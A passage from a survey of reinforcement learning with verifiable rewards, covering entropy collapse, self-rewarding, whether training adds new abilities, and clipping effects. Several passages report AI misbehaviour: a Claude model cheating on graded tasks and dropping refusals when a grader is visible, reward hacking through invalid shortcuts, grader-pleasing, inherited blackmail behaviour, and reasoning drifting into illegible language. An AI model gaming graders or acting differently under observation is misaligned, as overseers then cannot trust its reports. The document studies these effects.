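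Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to starting entropy, which is higher in base models and gives them more room to improve. He and colleagues found that high entropy did not prevent collapse. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B both started with higher entropy than fine-tuned models from the same families, and both collapsed sooner, the Llama base model within 40 steps. These findings are compatible because a model can gain a lot from learning a format and still be bad at identifying which of its answers are right.

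### What delays the collapse

To test whether rewarding confidence corrects a model's mistakes, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, with the average log-probability as the reward. On 22 problems, the model's top answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. On the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

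Training on one problem can still help with another. In a follow-up, the researchers trained the model separately on six problems for which the highest-scoring response was usually wrong. The model's answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. This outcome was likely, however, because these two problems had improved in the first experiment, and the model's confident responses to them were already mostly right. The result shows that sharpening carries over between problems, but it provides little evidence of how often this helps.

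Whether training collapsed depended on the size of the training set. He et al. trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, with voting as the reward and 600 steps in every run. Accuracy held up with 32 or 128 problems, but sets of 512 or more led to collapse. The run with 32 problems moved about half as far from the base model as the run with 512, and they suggest that a small set changes the model only locally.

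A simpler explanation for part of the effect may be that small sets run out of training signal sooner. Once all rollouts for a problem agree, that problem gives no more signal. In 600 steps, the model saw each problem in the 32-problem set 600 times and each problem in the largest set about once. Training on a small set nearly stops early, while a large set keeps supplying problems on which the votes are still split. A run that replaced problems with new ones once their rollouts agreed could distinguish the two explanations.

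Training on small sets improved accuracy even when the majority votes were wrong. In one test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the base model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was still wrong on every problem, yet accuracy on two separate competition benchmarks had improved. The model had evidently learned something general, perhaps the answer format, while settling on wrong answers to the training problems. Because the method works on small sets, it is attractive for test-time training, where the set is small by nature. On 40 competition problems, training on the majority vote improved accuracy without collapse. However, a user would have no warning about which final answers were wrong.

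With a larger set, the practical remedy is to stop early. Shafayat et al. recommend tracking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers, which is enough to find the peak. He et al. use the time to collapse as a diagnostic of how much a model will gain from ordinary RLVR. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under voting gained more from RLVR, and the test needed less than a fifth as many tokens as running RLVR on all seven. They define collapse as the step at which the agreement between the voting reward and the true reward drops below 1%. Measuring that agreement requires known answers, although they say the test does not.

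*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* looks for a better signal inside the model. Its method, CoVo, divides each response into steps and, after every step, measures the probability the model assigns to each final answer that occurred in the group. In correct responses, the response's own answer tends to become the most probable early and stay that way, while in incorrect ones the probabilities shift between answers for longer. CoVo rewards this consistency and adds a bonus for less predictable text. It brought Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 51.2% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 51.8% for GRPO with known answers. The signal still comes from the model's own probabilities, though, so an error the model makes consistently can be rewarded like a correct answer. If a model answered "0" to everything, its responses would count as consistent because the group would contain no other answer.

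A model can also judge its answers directly, which works best when checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues tried this on Countdown, where the judge only has to confirm that an expression reaches the target. The judge's verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the policy learned to exploit them, but then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. With an instruction-tuned model, accuracy rose from above 60% to above 80% under either of two judging prompts, while the base model learned with only one of them. Countdown is close to ideal for self-judging, but an essay or a long proof can be as hard to check as to write, and a model is likely to overlook the same problems when judging one as when writing it.

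### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A verifier that checks responses against the correct answer rules out the constant answer "0", but it rewards any method that reaches the correct answer, even an invalid one. For example, a model asked to simplify 16/64 might strike out the two sixes and write 1/4, which earns the full reward. If striking out digits is the model's more common approach to this problem, training strengthens it relative to proper division.

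Training on other problems can correct this error. The same trick turns 12/24 into 1/4, which the verifier scores 0. Suppose, as in the earlier example of two methods, that 60% of responses use the shortcut and 20% use a sound method that succeeds 95% of the time. The shortcut's share then grows at first if it works on more than about 74% of the training problems. As in that example, its share later shrinks if the sound method still appears in the samples. Training only on a narrow set of problems where the shortcut nearly always works would remove this correction.

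Broken tasks reinforce cheating even more strongly, since cheating may be the only way to pass them. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts that the model cheated readily on other graded tasks. Where nothing suggested grading, it behaved no worse than ordinary Claude and still refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. When the prompt announced a grade and the grader was visible, it did things that it otherwise refused to do. The habit had spread beyond the training tasks to anything that looked like a test, but not to situations in general.

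### One format crowds out the rest

Researchers can't easily trace a model's habits to the data it was trained on before reinforcement learning, because few developers publish that data. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on general mathematical text and up to three collections of worked solutions, each in a recognizable format. Two of the collections used different kinds of program code, and the third used ordinary prose. They then trained the models with PPO on school word problems, rewarding correct final answers.

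A 150-million-parameter model that had learned all three formats switched almost entirely to one of them, a simple style of Python code called TinyGSM, within the first pass through the problems. Its accuracy rose most during the same period. By the end of training, majority-vote accuracy over 64 responses had risen by about 5%, but pass@64 had declined. With a KL coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.001, the model still wrote some solutions in prose and reached about the same pass@1, and its pass@64 did not decline.

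Neither the most common format nor the most accurate one always becomes dominant. In one run, 62% of the initial responses used the other code format and 28% used TinyGSM, yet TinyGSM became dominant. A second run doubled the amount of the other format in the original training data. The initial shares were similar and TinyGSM was still more accurate, but the other format became dominant. The model was less accurate at the end than in the first run, and it got worse late in training.

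The update rule for a simple list of answers suggests that a modest difference in accuracy can decide which format wins. Suppose each format has one logit, the split is 62% to 28%, and the remaining 10% of responses all fail. The common format then gains faster only if it is at least 92% as accurate as the rarer one. The rule alone can explain the second run only if the two accuracies were close at the start. Another possible explanation is that the common format's accuracy improved faster during training, which the rule leaves out.

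A larger model, with a billion parameters and trained on the same three collections, moved towards prose instead, although prose was its least common format at the start. Zhao and colleagues think the larger model had the capacity to solve problems in words, while the smaller one depended on code. In most of their runs, the model came to favour the format in which it was most accurate.

Training also made some habits consistent that had no effect on correctness. A small model trained only on TinyGSM used to begin its programs with a description in either single or double quotation marks, but it settled on one kind during reinforcement learning. The verifier ran the same check either way, so the choice must have come from a chance association with success or from the advantage that common variants have in training.

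### Habits that travel with success

Population genetics has a formula for how a trait spreads when selection acts on something else. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it, under its usual name of the Price equation, to reinforcement learning. Let s be 1 for a response that has the trait and 0 for one that lacks it, and let w be the factor by which an update multiplies that response's probability. Because w averages 1 under the old policy,

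change in the trait's frequency = Cov(s, w)

If the update favours rewarded responses, traits that correlate with reward become more common, whether or not they helped earn it.

Suppose half of a model's responses are careful and succeed 80% of the time, while the careless half succeed 20% of the time. The phrase "Let me check" opens 60% of the careful responses and 20% of the careless ones, or 40% overall, but does not improve the answers. An exact filter that keeps only correct responses raises the phrase's frequency to 52%. If careful and careless responses keep their success rates, a second round of sampling and filtering raises it to 58% and a third to 59%. It cannot pass 60%, its frequency among careful responses, because once every response is careful the phrase no longer predicts success. If a habit climbs to 100%, something else must also be favouring it, such as the drift towards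 common variants.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the equation on a policy with a few possible actions. Each action had a hidden quality that determined its reward, and a trait that was correlated with quality to a varying degree. Under GRPO, positively correlated traits spread and negatively correlated ones declined, and the equation closely matched both changes. The equation is an identity, so close agreement is expected when every term can be computed exactly. In a large model, researchers have to estimate the covariance from samples, and the estimate may be too noisy to be useful.

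A covariance also does not identify the cause. It would look the same whether "Let me check" made the model more careful or merely accompanied care, and a developer who wants to remove a bad habit needs to know which. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses this need with Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework meant to let developers measure and compare the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers focus mainly on misaligned traits, which are tendencies to act against what developers intend, and want to remove the pressure that produces such a trait instead of suppressing the symptom. They report confirming the framework in experiments across several training pipelines and models.

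According to the behavioral selection model from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, a pattern in a language model's thinking spreads to the extent that it causes behaviour that training selects. The pattern's final strength also depends on how readily the language model adopted it in the first place. *Echo Chamber* illustrates both factors, since which format won depended on each format's accuracy and on the model's original training data.

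Selection for reward could also favour models that care about pleasing the grader. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this on checkpoints from different points in an RLVR run. They used invented documents to teach each checkpoint that its grader and another authority wanted different things, then measured which one it tried to please. They reported that the preference for pleasing the grader grew during training. The LessWrong contributor vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the tendency depends on the model or the training tasks.

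Removing the responses that display a bad habit may not remove the habit. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini trained with supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. Two of its odd traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test scenario, came largely from the teacher model that wrote its training responses. Dropping some small sets of prompts from the training data left the traits in place, but having a different teacher answer those same prompts removed them. Engels and Nanda could not identify which features of the data carried the traits. In filtered self-distillation the model is its own teacher, so trying this remedy requires responses from another model.

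## Does narrowing stop a model from learning anything new?

Researchers have disagreed since early 2025 about whether RLVR can teach a model anything new. RLVR can only reward responses that the model samples, so it seems that training should make the model more reliable at what it can already do without adding new abilities. The disagreement is partly about the facts and partly about what counts as new. Whether a model learns anything new is also a separate question from whether it narrows, because it can lose some solutions and learn others in the same run.

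### More attempts favour the base model

Much of the later work responds to a study that Yue and colleagues released in April 2025 and revised that November. For mathematics, they compared models before and after RLVR on six benchmarks, ranging from school word problems to AIME. The models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a mathematics version of the 7-billion-parameter model, and Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested two programming models and one that answers mathematical questions about images.

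The trained models solved more problems than the base models when each problem got only a few attempts, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level problems in mathematics and science, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 24 more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem, or roughly 9% of the set. The base models also overtook the trained models on programming and image questions.

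Changing the training algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues trained one model with six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and each result's pass@1 was 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256. Sampling 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 8 helped slightly. A KL penalty with coefficient 0.001 should in theory protect rare solutions, but it lowered pass@128 a lot while leaving pass@1 about the same. When they raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, the gap between the two models shrank only a little, so low entropy is only part of the explanation.

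One objection is that base models guess more. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of finding it within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. For each model, they checked 25 school word problems that it had solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's. On AIME, where guessing is a greater risk, they found one for five of the base model's six problems and four of the trained model's six. These samples are small, but guessing can hardly explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

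Yue and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that the base model already contains the reasoning paths the trained model uses. As evidence, they sampled 16 responses from each model to two AIME problems and computed the perplexity of the trained model's responses under the base model. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so a low value means predictable text. The trained model's responses were about as predictable to the base model as its own most typical ones.

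However, an average over tokens can hide the step that matters. Suppose a 500-token solution depends on one idea that the base model would produce once in a million tries. That idea adds 13.8 to the total negative log-probability but only 0.028 to the per-token average, so perplexity rises by less than 3%. The result therefore shows that the two models write in a similar way, but it can't rule out a decisive step that the base model almost never takes.

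The study also tested a model of the same size that had learned from the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. This distilled model scored clearly higher than the base model at every value of k tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can bring in new reasoning patterns while current RLVR does not. But DeepSeek-R1 itself gained much of its skill through reinforcement learning. The comparison shows that a small model can gain abilities from a stronger one, but it doesn't establish how the stronger model acquired them.

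### Gains and losses counted separately

An average score can fall even when a model makes real gains, if its losses are larger. In *The Invisible Leash*, first released in July 2025, Wu and colleagues measured gains and losses separately by sampling between 1,024 and 16,384 responses to each problem from each model. The table shows how many problems each pair of models solved.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Solved only after RLVR | Solved only before RLVR |
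|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5 billion parameters | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Losses outnumbered gains in every row. The ratio was 3.6 to 1 for ProRL, while the difference for Phi-4 was small enough to be due to chance. Even ProRL could still solve 93% of the problems that its starting model could solve, so the models kept most of their abilities.

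The starting models also left little room for gains. ProRL's starting model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, already solved 91% of the mathematics problems at these large budgets. After training, OLMo 2, the weakest starting model, solved 12% of the problems it could not solve before, compared with 6% for ProRL.

Wu and colleagues found the split between token entropy and answer entropy, described earlier for ProRL, in a larger model too. After a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, its token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29, while its answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Its responses became more than three times as long, so there were more points where the next token was uncertain before the model reached the same answer. Part of the fall in answer entropy reflects fewer wrong answers, since accuracy rose from 43% to 61%.

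They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems with either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO, then tested it on six benchmarks with 256 attempts per problem. After fine-tuning, the model solved 101 problems it could not solve before and failed 50 it previously could. After DAPO, it gained 48 and lost 112. They attribute the difference to the training objective. However, the model also gets different information from the two methods, since fine-tuning gives it worked solutions to copy, while DAPO only marks its own attempts right or wrong.

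### Learning one problem at another's expense

Competition between answers to a single prompt cannot explain why a model can stop solving a problem that was never in its training data. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, attribute such losses to interference between problems. An update on one prompt also changes the model's responses to others, because they share parameters. Nguyen and colleagues call the interference negative when rewarding a correct solution to one problem makes a correct solution to another less likely.

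In one experiment, the base model wrote four responses to each training problem, and researchers tracked the probability of the correct ones during RLVR. That probability fell, and each update did more harm as training went on. Clipping gave little protection because it limits probability changes only for responses in the current batch. Outside the batch, the share of responses whose probabilities moved beyond the clipping limits rose steadily.

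A fall in the probability of old responses is weak evidence by itself, because any training that changes a model lowers that probability on average, as noted for DPO. Nguyen and colleagues therefore compared pairs of checkpoints and found that pairs with more interference tended to have a larger drop in pass@128. This is more informative, but checkpoints that are further apart tend to differ more on both measures, so the correlation does not show that one causes the other.

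Their most concrete example is Qwen2.5-Math, which sometimes reasons in program code and sometimes in ordinary language. On the training problems, ordinary language was more accurate at first, and RLVR gradually moved the model towards it. This shift carried over to the Minerva benchmark, where code had been more accurate, and the model's coverage there shrank.

Nguyen and colleagues call the overall result "winner-take-all" because problems that the model already often solves produce most of the successes and so dominate the updates. With GRPO, however, a problem that the model always solves produces no update.

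As a remedy, they trained only on problems the model got wrong with greedy decoding, and added a penalty for forgetting the base model's responses. For the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@256 on Minerva was 66.9% before training, 60.7% after GRPO and 71.7% with the remedy. Single-attempt accuracy was also slightly higher with the remedy than with GRPO. This supports the idea that training on easy problems causes much of the drop in pass@256, although the forgetting penalty may account for some of the improvement.

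### Most updates go to problems already within reach

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls at large k but dispute what this means. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the benefit to pass@k of a small increase in p is

d pass@k / dp = k(1 − p)^(k−1)

Suppose one of eight rollouts is correct, so the estimate of p is 1/8. Pass@256 is then 1 − (7/8)^256, which differs from 1 by about one part in 700 trillion. The slope of pass@256 with respect to p is 256 for a problem with no observed success, where the estimate of p is 0, but less than a trillionth for this one. Further training on this problem can raise pass@1, but it adds practically nothing to pass@256 and continues to concentrate the policy. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining.

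In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. The share of problems with seven or eight correct rollouts rose from 16% to 64%, so more and more of the training went to problems the model could already solve almost every time. Stopping after the fifth pass would have lost little accuracy, because between then and the twentieth pass, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

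The argument treats each problem separately, but an update on one problem also changes how the model handles others. Chen and colleagues' own evidence of new abilities comes from benchmark problems outside the training set, which the model can only have learned to solve by practising on other problems. Updates on solved problems may therefore still teach the model to solve new ones.

To look for such gains, they tested each saved model on three benchmarks, with 256 attempts per problem. The base model had solved 711 problems and failed on 265. After two passes, the trained model solved 70 of the 265. By the end of training, it solved only 38 of the 265 and failed on 152 of the 711.

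Some of these changes must be due to luck. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails 256 times in a row 28% of the time, so a problem may look newly solvable after training only because the base model was unlucky. Chen and colleagues therefore counted how often the successful model had solved each problem. If training had no effect, a problem solved five times across both tests would have all five successes in the test after training about 3% of the time.

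| Correct responses from the model that solved the problem | Newly solved at the end | Lost at the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 38 | 152 |
| At least two | 17 | 91 |
| At least five | 3 | 32 |

Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, because the two sets of responses would be interchangeable. Losses outnumber gains 4 to 1, so the losses are real. The gains are harder to establish. Requiring stricter evidence raises the ratio to about 11 to 1, and so many problems were tested that luck could have produced some of the three with five or more successes. A second set of 256 responses from the base model would give a direct estimate of how many of the 265 problems it can solve by luck.

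Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that does not depend on these borderline cases. They trained separate models, each updated only on problems solved zero, one, four or eight times out of eight. Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, while training on problems with more successes could lower it. They used this result to design Bayesian Boundary Gating, a training method that puts most of the weight on problems the model seldom or never solves.

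A model can learn even from problems on which it always fails. Ordinary GRPO makes no update in that case, but Chen and colleagues gave each failure a fixed reward of −1, which makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and lets other answers gain. The model can also solve many of these problems occasionally, since it still fails eight times in a row 87% of the time on a problem with a pass@256 of 99%. Training only on failures may therefore raise pass@256 by spreading the model's attempts more widely, without teaching it a new method. Still, the experiment shows that reinforcement learning does not have to reduce pass@256, and that the usual decline depends on which problems are used for the updates.

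### Tasks where the base model is weak

If strong base models have little left to learn, new abilities should be easier to find on unfamiliar tasks. ProRL is the best-known attempt to show this. Its developers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO for far longer than usual. To keep it exploring, they used separate upper and lower clipping limits and a KL penalty, and periodically replaced the reference model. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL kept extending what the model could solve on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks, while progress on others levelled off.

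Wu and colleagues' retest partly supports this. With very large numbers of attempts, ProRL beat its starting model on puzzles including Boxnet, a dice task and one-dimensional pattern completion. The starting model won on family relationships, power functions and the leg-counting task described earlier. Four people, including Mingjie Liu and Yejin Choi, worked on both ProRL and the retest.

Wu and colleagues explain the gains in two ways. On some tasks, the starting model could already do the separate steps but rarely combined them correctly, and RLVR made the right combination common. On others, it could already produce the answer but not in the required format. The first kind of gain is harder to dismiss as evidence of new reasoning than the second, because combining familiar steps in a new way is a large part of solving any unfamiliar problem.

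Results from other models also depend on the task. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) tested Guru, a pair of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, trained on several subjects. Both solved more Zebra Puzzle problems than their base models, even with many attempts. Zebra Puzzle is a logic task that probably appears less often in the base models' training text than mathematics does. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model overtook Guru when given enough attempts, but the 32-billion-parameter base model never did.

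In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report the clearest case of a model learning a new ability. They adapted Manufactoria, an old browser game about building factories that sort robots, into a programming language that no model could have seen before. In one family of puzzles, the program has to recognize whether a strip of coloured marks contains a given sequence. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Given those 12,800 failures, its average success rate was almost certainly below one in 4,000.

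Ordinary GRPO made no progress because no attempt earned a reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. The programs improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with almost none passing every test. The researchers then switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. The trained model solved every test puzzle.

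For practical purposes, the model had learned to do something it could not do before. The partial credit was essential, which suggests that the difficulty with such tasks is the lack of a reward to learn from, and that reinforcement learning can overcome it when the reward is informative enough. However, the test puzzles belonged to the same family as the 742 training puzzles, so one good strategy could solve them all. In a separate set of programming tasks, trained models could handle harder versions and new combinations of familiar problems, but they generally failed when a problem called for a different kind of solution. Similarly, on *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier benchmark of mathematical problems, accuracy rose on the skills that the models practised but stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy.

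A few worked examples can also provide the first successes. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to predict what a chain of four operations does to a string of characters. Direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy. Supervised training on composed examples brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, using half as many total tokens as the direct run. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts, but only if the model had first seen some two-part examples. Knowing the separate skills was not enough, although an earlier study had found that it can be. The reason for the difference is unclear.

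Agents that use tools can also gather information that repeated guessing can't supply. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool, one with GRPO on 200 questions and the other by fine-tuning on expert solutions to the same questions. Some questions need two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality. The researchers gave each model 64 attempts at 100 test questions of each kind.

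| Test questions | Gained with GRPO | Lost with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 5 | 1 |
| Two independent searches | 5 | 1 |
| Mathematics, without search or training | 3 | 3 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends what agents can do. The mathematics row is a reason for caution, because three problems were gained and three lost in a subject outside the training. Five gains and one loss is only slightly better than that, although the ten gains and two losses for both kinds of search together are stronger evidence. Fine-tuning did worse on the dependent searches, with three gains and seven losses, but it did better in Wu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, so neither method is consistently better at preserving abilities.

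It is also unclear whether longer training helps. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that RLVR narrows a model at first and extends its abilities later, once training begins to raise the probability of rarer solutions. ProRL's results are consistent with this, but Chen and colleagues found that the number of newly solved problems peaked early and then fell. ProRL also used several measures to maintain exploration, so its gains may not come from longer training alone.

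### New behaviour and stranger language

Learning a new task may also change how a model writes. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) use "language drift" for reasoning that departs from ordinary human usage, with odd grammar or words used in new senses. They argue that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour, so it should appear when the base model cannot already do the task.

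They trained three small base models on school word problems, with five random seeds for each method. The base models tended to answer a question and then continue with questions they had made up, so the verifier, which read only the last answer, often missed a correct first answer. For the base models, the table counts both the answers the verifier accepted and the correct first answers it missed. To measure legibility, three other small models tried to guess the final answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. A negative number means the reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after supervised fine-tuning.

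| Model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After fine-tuning | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. Its reasoning stayed as legible as the fine-tuned version's. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and their reasoning became harder to follow, even when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. Llama and Gemma models trained with different seeds were also worse at following one another's reasoning than their fine-tuned counterparts were, apparently because each run had developed its own habits.

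This fits the idea that RLVR mostly sharpens existing behaviour on familiar tasks and produces new behaviour on unfamiliar ones. But "novel" is too strong a word here. If Llama's 8% accuracy were spread evenly over the problems, its pass@64 would be above 99%, so the task may have been hard for the model but not beyond it. The result also comes from only three small models and one dataset, so other differences between Qwen and the rest could explain it.

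Sullivan and Koller prove that RLVR puts no limit on how far a model drifts from people, because it rewards only the final answer, while supervised fine-tuning does limit this drift. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reachable reward, and warn that people may have to accept less readable reasoning to get better performance. But the proof does not show that clear reasoning must reduce accuracy, because their definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. A model that wrote perfectly clear English and always gave the right answer would also drift without limit from people who sometimes get it wrong.

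### What success over many attempts can show

A model gives nearly every text some probability, so hardly any solution is strictly new to it. Experiments can test whether a solution has become common enough to find. If a base model fails in all of 256 attempts, its success rate is below about 1.2% with 95% confidence, and if it fails in all of 16,384, the rate is below about 0.02%. Neither result shows that the model lacks the ability. That caveat matters little in practice when the trained model succeeds most of the time, as in Manufactoria, but one success in 256 attempts is very weak evidence that training made the solution more common.

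A model can learn to solve new problems in training without its pass@k score changing, since gains and losses may cancel. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting how many problems the base model solved but the trained model did not. These are often problems with a low success rate, where extra attempts and a verifier help most. Evaluations should also list the problems gained, with the number of successful attempts on each.

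The score also depends on the temperature, the prompt, the permitted length and the way a program extracts the answer, and it doesn't measure how a model solves a problem. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) sorted Countdown solutions by the structure of the calculation and found that trained models could handle more numbers than in training and use structures they had not practised, though some deeply nested calculations remained difficult. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined the model's internals and found 13 features, or recurring patterns of internal activity, whose link to reasoning was undetectable early in RLVR and clear by the end. Changes like these could accompany new abilities, but only a test on suitable problems can establish that the model has gained any.

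In 2026, AI systems settled long-standing open problems in mathematics, including by disproving the unit distance conjecture. Sullivan and Koller credit such advances mainly to larger-scale reinforcement learning. The results are strong evidence against a general limit on what these systems can discover, but they do not show how much of the progress came from reinforcement learning rather than from stronger base models, tools and large numbers of attempts.

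## Can entropy be kept up directly?

Developers can change the training rule to stop token entropy from falling, and most of the methods they have tried work. The evidence that this also keeps the model's solutions diverse is weaker.

### A bonus for uncertainty

The oldest method adds the policy's entropy H to the objective, with a weight τ:

J = E[R] + τH(π)

This is the KL-penalized objective of RLHF with a uniform distribution over all responses in place of the reference model. Its optimum is therefore

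π(y) ∝ e^(R(y)/τ)

An entropy bonus makes equally rewarded responses equally likely, even if some were rare at first, whereas a KL penalty keeps their original proportions. The drawback is that wrong responses, which far outnumber correct ones, also keep some probability.

Suppose 10 responses are correct and earn 1, while a million are wrong and earn 0. The correct ones together have a probability of

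10e^(1/τ) / (10e^(1/τ) + 1,000,000)

This is above 99.9% at τ = 0.05 but only about 18% at τ = 0.1. With a trillion wrong responses, it would be about 0.5% even at τ = 0.05. A safe weight therefore depends on the number of wrong responses, which nobody knows and which varies between prompts.

Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, argues that this imbalance makes the bonus less effective in language models than in robotics and games. In a toy problem with 100,000 possible actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when only one or five were.

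The optimal policy for a real language model would be useless, because it would write random text followed by the right answer. Most texts that end in the right answer are gibberish, and a verifier that checks only the final answer gives them full reward. Real runs start from a trained model and stop long before this point, but they can drift towards it. When Xu and colleagues used a fixed weight of 0.01, entropy grew uncontrollably after about 400 steps, and responses became much longer.

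Shen's remedy, AEnt, ignores the least likely quarter or third of the vocabulary when computing entropy. It also raises the weight of the entropy bonus when entropy falls below a set range and lowers it when entropy rises above that range. For a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, accuracy over six benchmarks averaged 45.0% with GRPO, 45.2% with an ordinary entropy bonus and 46.8% with AEnt. AEnt reached GRPO's best score in 35 GPU-hours, compared with 57 for GRPO, but took 69 to reach its own best score.

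The reason for the gain is unclear. Removing a third of a 100,000-token vocabulary reduces the vocabulary term in Shen's error bound by less than 4%. In one comparison, a constant weight scored about as well as an adaptive one, although the adaptive weight prevented a surge in entropy and response length.

### What clipping does to rare tokens

Under the usual clipping limit, a rewarded token stops contributing to the update once its probability rises 20% above its starting value. A token that starts at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, but one that starts at 90% can never reach it, because its probability would have to be 108%. *DAPO* (2025) identifies this imbalance as a cause of entropy collapse. In its runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 20%.

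DAPO's remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%. If a rewarded token's probability rose by the full limit in every batch, it would take 22 batches to go from 1% to 50% under the old limit and 16 under the new one.

Loosening the lower limit lowers entropy instead, because training can then push the probability of rare tokens in failed responses down too far. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that both limits shift entropy even when rewards are random, so clipping can change entropy without any useful signal from the verifier.

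DAPO added its changes to GRPO one at a time. Adding Clip-Higher raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%, while the full set of changes raised it from 30% to 50%. The gain from each change depends on the order in which the changes are added, so the 2 points are a rough estimate of Clip-Higher's value.

Clip-Higher has no target entropy, so entropy can keep rising, as it did in a run with a 32-billion-parameter model in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*. Jin and colleagues found that more updates per batch made entropy rise faster under Clip-Higher. With one update per batch, Clip-Higher has no effect, because the new and old probabilities are still equal when the update begins.

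### Rounding errors that look like collapse

Clipping also depends on how precisely the software stores probabilities. Many training programs use bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit number format that covers a wide range of values in coarse steps. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* shows that common software rounds log-probabilities to this format before computing the ratio of new to old probability. Even when the rounding errors in the logarithm average to zero, they make the ratio slightly too large on average. Tokens then reach the upper clipping limit too early and the lower one too late, and both reduce entropy.

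For a token with 1% probability, this average error is less than 0.01%, so the coarse spacing of BF16 values may matter more. Near −4.6, the logarithm of 1%, these values are 1/32 apart, so the computed ratio can be 1.17 or 1.21 but nothing in between. This shifts the effective limits from 1.20 and 0.80 to about 1.19 and 0.79, again in the direction that lowers entropy.

The researchers removed the rounding and switched to FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps but a narrower range. They tested this on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to complete tasks. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, entropy under DAPO collapsed before the changes and rose rapidly after them. They made both changes together, so the test does not separate their effects.

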